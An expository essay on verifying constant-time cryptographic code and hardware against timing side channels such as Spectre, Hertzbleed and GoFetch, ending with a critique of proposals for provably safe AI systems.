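A constant-time program never branches on secret data, so secrets don't affect which instruction comes next. It also never uses secret data to choose a memory address, because a processor fetches recently used data faster than other data. A stricter version also keeps secrets out of instructions whose duration depends on their inputs, such as division on some processors. Despite its name, a constant-time program can take longer on a longer message, as long as the length is public.

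To prove that a program obeys the rules, one needs a leakage model, a formal statement of what an observer is assumed to see. Cai, Song and Chen (2024), in *Towards Efficient Verification of Constant-Time Cryptographic Implementations*, use a common one. At every branch or loop, the observer learns the value of the condition. At every access to an array, the observer learns the position in the array. Other steps reveal nothing. Let O(r) be the list of everything the observer learns during a run r. The program is constant-time if

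O(r) = O(r′)

for any two complete runs r and r′ with the same public inputs. The secrets can differ between the two runs, so the observer's list tells nothing about them. Despite the name, the model has no clock in it. It replaces time with a list of things that are known to affect time.

The strictness of the model determines which programs pass. *Verifying Constant-Time Implementations* (Almeida, Barbosa and colleagues, 2016) shows this with three versions of a function that copies part of an array, starting from a secret position. The first version tests at each position whether it lies in the part to be copied, and these branches reveal the start. The second has no such branch, but it writes to the first cell of the output until it reaches the secret position and only then moves on, so its memory addresses reveal the start. It also uses a division instruction whose duration can vary.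 The third avoids all of these leaks by going through the whole output for every position of the input. To copy 100 items out of 1,000, it needs 100,000 passes through its inner loop, while the first version needs 1,000 passes through a single loop.

### Comparing two runs

*DALC-CT* (Njungle, Kayang and colleagues, 2026) uses a password check as a small test case. The function compares the password with a guess one character at a time and returns 0 at the first mismatch. If the password is "secret", the guess "secure" fails at the fourth character and "banana" fails at the first. A later mismatch takes longer, so anyone who can time the function precisely enough can find the password one letter at a time. For six lower-case letters, that takes at most 156 guesses, although there are almost 309 million possible passwords.

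The repaired function always checks every character. It computes the exclusive-or of each pair, which is 0 when the two characters match, and collects the results in a variable r. It then returns 1 if r is 0, and 0 otherwise. Both versions compute the same function, so the leak is intensional.

A verifier can tell the two versions apart by running two copies of the program side by side, with the same guess but possibly different passwords. At every branch and array access, it asserts that the copies agree. If the guess is "secure" and the passwords are "secret" and "secure", the copies of the first version agree for three characters, and then one finds a mismatch and the other does not. The assertion fails, and the two passwords are a counterexample. In the repaired version, the only branch tests whether the loop has reached the end, and the only array index is the loop counter. Neither depends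 on the password, so the verifier can prove the assertions for all passwords without trying each one.

Almeida and colleagues built their tool, ct-verif, on this idea. They proved that a program is constant-time exactly when the combined program never fails an assertion, and checked the proof for a small programming language in the proof assistant Coq. Comparing two runs usually takes a lot of computation, because each copy can take a different path and the verifier must consider every combination. But ct-verif can stop as soon as the copies take different paths, because that already shows the program is not constant-time, so the combined program has only as many paths as the original.

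This does not get around undecidability, because whether an arbitrary program ever fails an assertion is also undecidable. A tool of this kind will therefore sometimes run out of time or stop without an answer. It helps that the rules are strict. Almeida and colleagues point out that a looser requirement, such as keeping the total time within a small interval, would be much less suitable for automatic checking.

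### What the tools have found

In 2016 Almeida and colleagues ran ct-verif on parts of several widely used cryptographic libraries, including OpenSSL and NaCl. Users only had to mark which inputs and outputs were public. Marking outputs matters because some programs break the rules harmlessly. For example, a function in NaCl checks whether an encrypted message is authentic and returns early if it isn't. That branch depends on the secret key, but it reveals only whether the message is authentic, which the function's return value reveals anyway.

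Ordinary testing and review had missed real leaks. Amazon's s2n library needed two repairs against timing attacks soon after its release, and the second dealt with a weakness that the first had introduced.

Cai and colleagues built CT-Prover as a faster tool. It starts with a quick taint analysis, which marks the secret inputs and every variable computed from them, directly or indirectly. If no marked variable reaches a branch or an array position, the program is constant-time. This analysis can raise false alarms. For example, the exclusive-or of a key with itself is always 0, but a variable computed this way is still marked. CT-Prover therefore passes unresolved cases to a more precise taint analysis and finally to a comparison of two runs.

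CT-Prover proved that 72 of 87 programs from cryptographic and arithmetic libraries were constant-time, and its fast analysis alone was enough for 70 of them. ct-verif failed on 16 of the 72, mostly because it reached the one-hour limit. On the other 56, CT-Prover was about 50 times faster.

The other 15 programs were not constant-time, including four from the BearSSL library that its developers had described as constant-time. In one of these, a loop skips the leading zero bytes of a secret prime, so the number of iterations reveals how many there are. The developers of BearSSL and Mbed TLS confirmed the weaknesses reported to them.

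These results are encouraging because they suggest that real software can be checked despite undecidability, but they leave a gap between the code that the tool checks and the instructions that the processor runs. Cai and colleagues analysed an intermediate form of each program, with most compiler optimisations switched off so that the compiler would not introduce leaks. A later stage of compilation could still introduce a leak by adding a branch. Almeida and colleagues had checked optimised code, which narrows the gap, but that code was also in an intermediate form. Some compilers have been proved to preserve the constant-time property, and using one would close the gap.

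Njungle and colleagues avoid the problem by examining the finished binary. Their tool runs it with different secrets, counts the executed instructions in each of 13 classes, and compares the counts between runs. With one compiler and no optimisation, the leaking password check loads data 242 times for the guess "secret" and 153 times for "secure". The repaired version loads data 259 times for both. The tool classified all 22 test programs correctly and exposed each leak within five runs.

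However, this is testing rather than proof, because a program may leak only for secrets that nobody tried. Comparing counts is also weaker than comparing runs. A program that looks up a table entry at a secret position breaks the rule about addresses, but it performs one load whatever the secret is, so its counts never change. Njungle and colleagues acknowledge that their method leaves out the effects of the cache, the small, fast memory that holds recently used data.

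### Checking the circuit as well

Even a perfectly compiled constant-time program relies on the processor to take the same time over the same instructions. Engineers describe processors in languages such as Verilog, so the same kind of proof is possible for hardware. *Solver-Aided Constant-Time Circuit Verification*, by Kıcı, v. Gleissenthall and colleagues (2021), presents a tool called Xenon that compares two runs of a circuit. It marks the input in a given clock cycle and follows the mark from register to register. If the mark always reaches the output in the same cycle in both runs, the circuit is constant-time.

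Most real processors fail this test. In one of the examples, an instruction sometimes has to wait for the result of an earlier one, so its timing depends on which instructions the program contains. The proof about the hardware succeeds only with added assumptions. The main one is that the sequence of instructions is public, which is guaranteed by a proof that the software follows the rule against secret branches.

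Xenon is fast because it proves one statement about the timing of each component and reuses it. One AES-256 encryption circuit has ten kinds of component, described in 856 lines, but these are nested so many times that writing out every copy takes 135,194 lines. Checking each kind of component once took less than three seconds, compared with more than six hours for the long version. The largest processor that Kıcı and colleagues verified, a microcontroller hardened against timing leaks, was about ten times the size of any similar processor verified before.

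### Processors that leak what the model omits

Cai and colleagues say that their leakage model omits instructions of variable duration and the internal features of particular processors. Attackers have exploited such features. In the Spectre attacks, the processor predicts the outcome of a branch and starts executing the next instructions before the outcome is computed. If the prediction is wrong, the processor cancels their results, but traces remain in the cache. A program that checks that a position lies inside an array before reading it can therefore still leak data from outside the array, even though it never reads that data in any run the model contains.

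Modern processors change their clock frequency to stay within limits on power and heat, and power use depends slightly on the data being processed. *Hertzbleed* (Wang, Paccagnella and colleagues, 2022) showed that a program's duration can therefore depend on a secret even when the number of cycles does not, and that an attacker can exploit this. Three billion cycles take one second at 3 gigahertz, but about 3.3 milliseconds longer at 2.99 gigahertz.

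The researchers attacked SIKE, a key-exchange method that was then a candidate for protecting data against quantum computers. They chose messages so that one bit of the key would decide whether the processor performed thousands of high-power or thousands of low-power operations. By timing the replies over a network, they recovered the whole key from implementations written to be constant-time. Mathematicians have since broken SIKE by an unrelated method. According to *Hertzbleed Attack*, the researchers' website, later work extended the timing attack to constant-time implementations of two other systems, ECDSA and Classic McEliece.

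How much this matters in practice is less clear. The later paper, *DVFS Frequently Leaks Secrets*, calls the attack at worst "a fundamental break in the constant-time programming principles", but describes the signal as coarse, noisy and difficult to exploit. Intel says all its processors are affected. Neither Intel nor AMD planned to change the processors' built-in code, and Intel instead advised software developers on protecting their programs.

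To save time, processors fetch data that a program will probably need soon. Some Apple processors also inspect the data they have already loaded, and if a value looks like a memory address, they fetch whatever is stored there. *GoFetch* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2024) used this to extract keys from constant-time implementations of four cryptographic methods, including the Diffie–Hellman code in OpenSSL and an RSA implementation in Go. The attack sent inputs that made a value inside the computation look like an address only if some guessed bits of the key were correct, then checked the cache to see whether the processor had fetched anything.

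The processor used secrets as memory addresses even though the attacked programs never did. Hertzbleed worked even on programs that always took the same number of steps. A formal proof that this code was constant-time would have been correct but wouldn't have prevented either attack, because the usual leakage model doesn't include clock frequency or memory accesses that the program itself doesn't make.

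A natural response is to model more of the processor. *Symbolic Verification of Cache Side-channel Freedom* (Chattopadhyay and Roychoudhury, 2018) does this for the cache. Its tool, CacheFix, either proves that a program's cache use is independent of the secret or finds a counterexample, taking an average of 75 seconds across 25 routines. It can also approve programs that break the constant-time rules but whose cache use doesn't depend on the secret. However, each proof applies only to processors with the kind of cache modeled, and the model still omits branch prediction and caches shared between programs.

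### Contracts between hardware and software

A more general reply is to divide the work between programmers and hardware designers. *Foundations of Hardware-Software Leakage Contracts* (Reineke, 2026) describes a contract that lists what each instruction may leak. Programmers prove that their program keeps secrets out of everything on that list, and hardware designers prove that their processor leaks nothing else.

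Reineke's example is a small processor that takes 32 cycles to divide, or one cycle if the divisor is 0 or 1. A contract under which each division leaks its divisor is sound for this processor, meaning it covers every leak. Under this contract, a program that always divides by 7 is safe, but one that divides by a secret is not. A contract under which only the number being divided leaks would be unsound, because dividing the same number by 0 and by 42 takes different times. A more precise contract could reveal only whether the divisor is 0 or 1. Precision is useful because a contract under which every operand leaks is also sound, but would forbid any computation on secrets.

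For a starting state s of the processor, which includes the program and its data, let C(s) be the list of everything the contract says may leak during the run. Let A(s) be what an attacker observes, cycle by cycle. The processor satisfies the contract if

C(s) = C(s′) ⇒ A(s) = A(s′)

for any two starting states s and s′ whose hidden parts, such as the contents of the cache, are the same. Now suppose a proof about the program shows that C(s) = C(s′) whenever s and s′ differ only in the secret. It follows that A(s) = A(s′), so the attacker learns nothing about the secret. This is how a proof about a program comes to cover a machine.

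Reineke's statement of this result has a small gap. The definition of a program's security on the hardware allows the two runs to start with different hidden states, but the contract covers only runs that start with the same one. Two runs that begin with different cache contents can take different times whatever the program does. Adding the requirement of identical starting hidden states to the definition repairs the result, but the guarantee then does not apply if an earlier program left traces of the secret in the cache.

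Checking the hardware is decidable, because a processor with a fixed amount of memory has finitely many states. But a circuit with 1,000 bits of storage has about 10³⁰¹ states, too many to check one by one. The tools look for statements that, once true, stay true in every later cycle, and try to derive the contract from them.

Wang, Mohr and colleagues (2025), in *Synthesis of Sound and Precise Leakage Contracts for Open-Source RISC-V Processors*, also automated the writing of contracts. Their tool, LeaSyn, simulates pairs of short programs to see which pairs an attacker could tell apart. It picks the contract that accounts for all the differences while revealing as little else as possible, then searches for a leak the contract doesn't cover. If it finds one, it adds that case and starts again. When the search finds no more leaks, LeaSyn attempts a full proof. It succeeded for all six open-source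 processors they tried, taking less than 48 hours for each. A person still has to supply the list of possible leaks that the tool chooses from.

These are mostly simple processors. One method works on a more complex open-source design called BOOM, but it produces only a list of instructions that are safe to use on secrets, and it rules out branches and memory accesses even on public data. Reineke writes that current techniques do not scale to complex commercial processors, whose designs are usually secret. Outsiders can only test those processors, by running pairs of programs that a contract treats as identical and looking for differences. This has uncovered previously unknown leaks in Intel and AMD processors. *Coverage-Guided Pre-Silicon Fuzzing of Open-Source Processors based on Leakage Contracts* (2025) applies similar testing to open designs before manufacture.

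Arm and Intel now promise that, in a special mode, the time certain instructions take does not depend on the data they process. The promise does not rule out timing variation from other causes, such as the speculative execution that Spectre exploits, and nobody has yet expressed it precisely as a leakage contract.

A sound contract would have to cover the circuit that GoFetch exploits, because that circuit is part of the processor's digital design. Since the processor may treat any loaded value as an address, the contract would have to list every loaded value as something that can leak, and a program could then hardly load a key from memory at all. That restriction is unwelcome, but the contract would have exposed the problem before the attack. A proof that counts cycles would miss Hertzbleed, because the leak lies in how long each cycle lasts. Reineke describes contracts for attackers who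 measure power, and researchers have verified one small processor against such a contract. But this requires a model of how the circuit's activity uses power, and someone has to compare that model with real chips.

### Proofs about AI systems

Some researchers want guarantees of this kind for AI. Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, argue that people can safely control artificial general intelligence only by building systems that provably meet human requirements. They write that people could require even a system nobody understands to supply a proof that an action it recommends is safe. Watts (2024) describes a hardware version, in which a drone would not take off unless its software came with such proofs.

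Undecidability is a weak objection to this proposal because the checker only has to check a proof that someone else has found, not decide whether an arbitrary program is safe. Checking a proof is mechanical and always ends. The checker rejects safe programs that lack a proof, but a drone grounded for that reason does little harm. Tegmark and Omohundro also expect AI to make theorem proving much easier, which would help with proofs about large processors.

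The weaker part is the proof's description of the world. According to Tegmark and Omohundro, what an AGI computes endangers people only if it results in "harmful actions in the world". If "actions" means outputs, this assumes that power swings and timing leaks do no harm. If it means every physical effect of running the system, the claim is hard to dispute, but the proof then needs a model of every physical effect that could do harm. They are confident that such models are possible, and say that the behaviour of physical, digital and even social systems can be "precisely modeled as formal systems".

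In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark (2023) asked for harm to be "impossible according to the laws of physics". No proof about a program can guarantee that by itself. It can establish that the harm does not occur if the machine and its surroundings behave as modeled. The laws of physics do not ensure that this condition holds, because they apply equally to chips with and without the prefetching circuit that GoFetch exploits. Somebody has to find out which chip is in the machine and whether the factory made it as designed.

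The AI researcher Ben Goertzel, quoted in *On Controllability of AI* (2020), raises the related doubt that a safety proof based on current physics might lose its relevance "when physics next gets revised". That could happen, but the attacks described here needed no new physics, because they used a variable clock and a prefetching circuit that engineers had deliberately put into the processors. An incomplete description of an existing machine therefore seems a more pressing worry than an error in current physics. Goertzel also suspects that any AGI design simple enough to prove safe would need an infeasible amount of computation. The small size of the processors verified so far gives this separate objection some support.

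Undecidability and an incomplete model are different problems. Suppose an imaginary device could correctly determine whether any program halts. It could then be used to decide whether a program is constant-time in Cai and colleagues' sense. One would write a search for two complete runs that have the same public inputs but give the observer different lists, and use the device to determine whether the search ever halts. This would remove the undecidability. But for an implementation of SIKE that follows the rules, the device would correctly report that the search never halts, and the key would still leak through the clock. Even a perfect check would miss this leak, because the model used to define constant-time leaves it out.

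The gap between model and machine affects outputs as well. If a Rowhammer attack flips bits in a program's data, the machine can return unacceptable answers despite a correct proof that the program never does, because the proof assumes that memory returns what was last stored in it. People who define harm by outputs alone therefore depend on a model of the hardware too, even if they can ignore heat and delay.

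When the model doesn't match the machine, engineers can also change the machine. They can switch off the prefetching circuit that GoFetch exploits, though according to *GoFetch* the standard setting for data-independent timing does this on Apple's M3 processors but not on the M1 or M2. They can turn off the feature that raises the clock above its base frequency, which slows the processor considerably. This kept the frequency fixed and stopped the leak in the Hertzbleed team's experiments, but *Hertzbleed Attack* warns that on some systems the frequency may still depend on the data.
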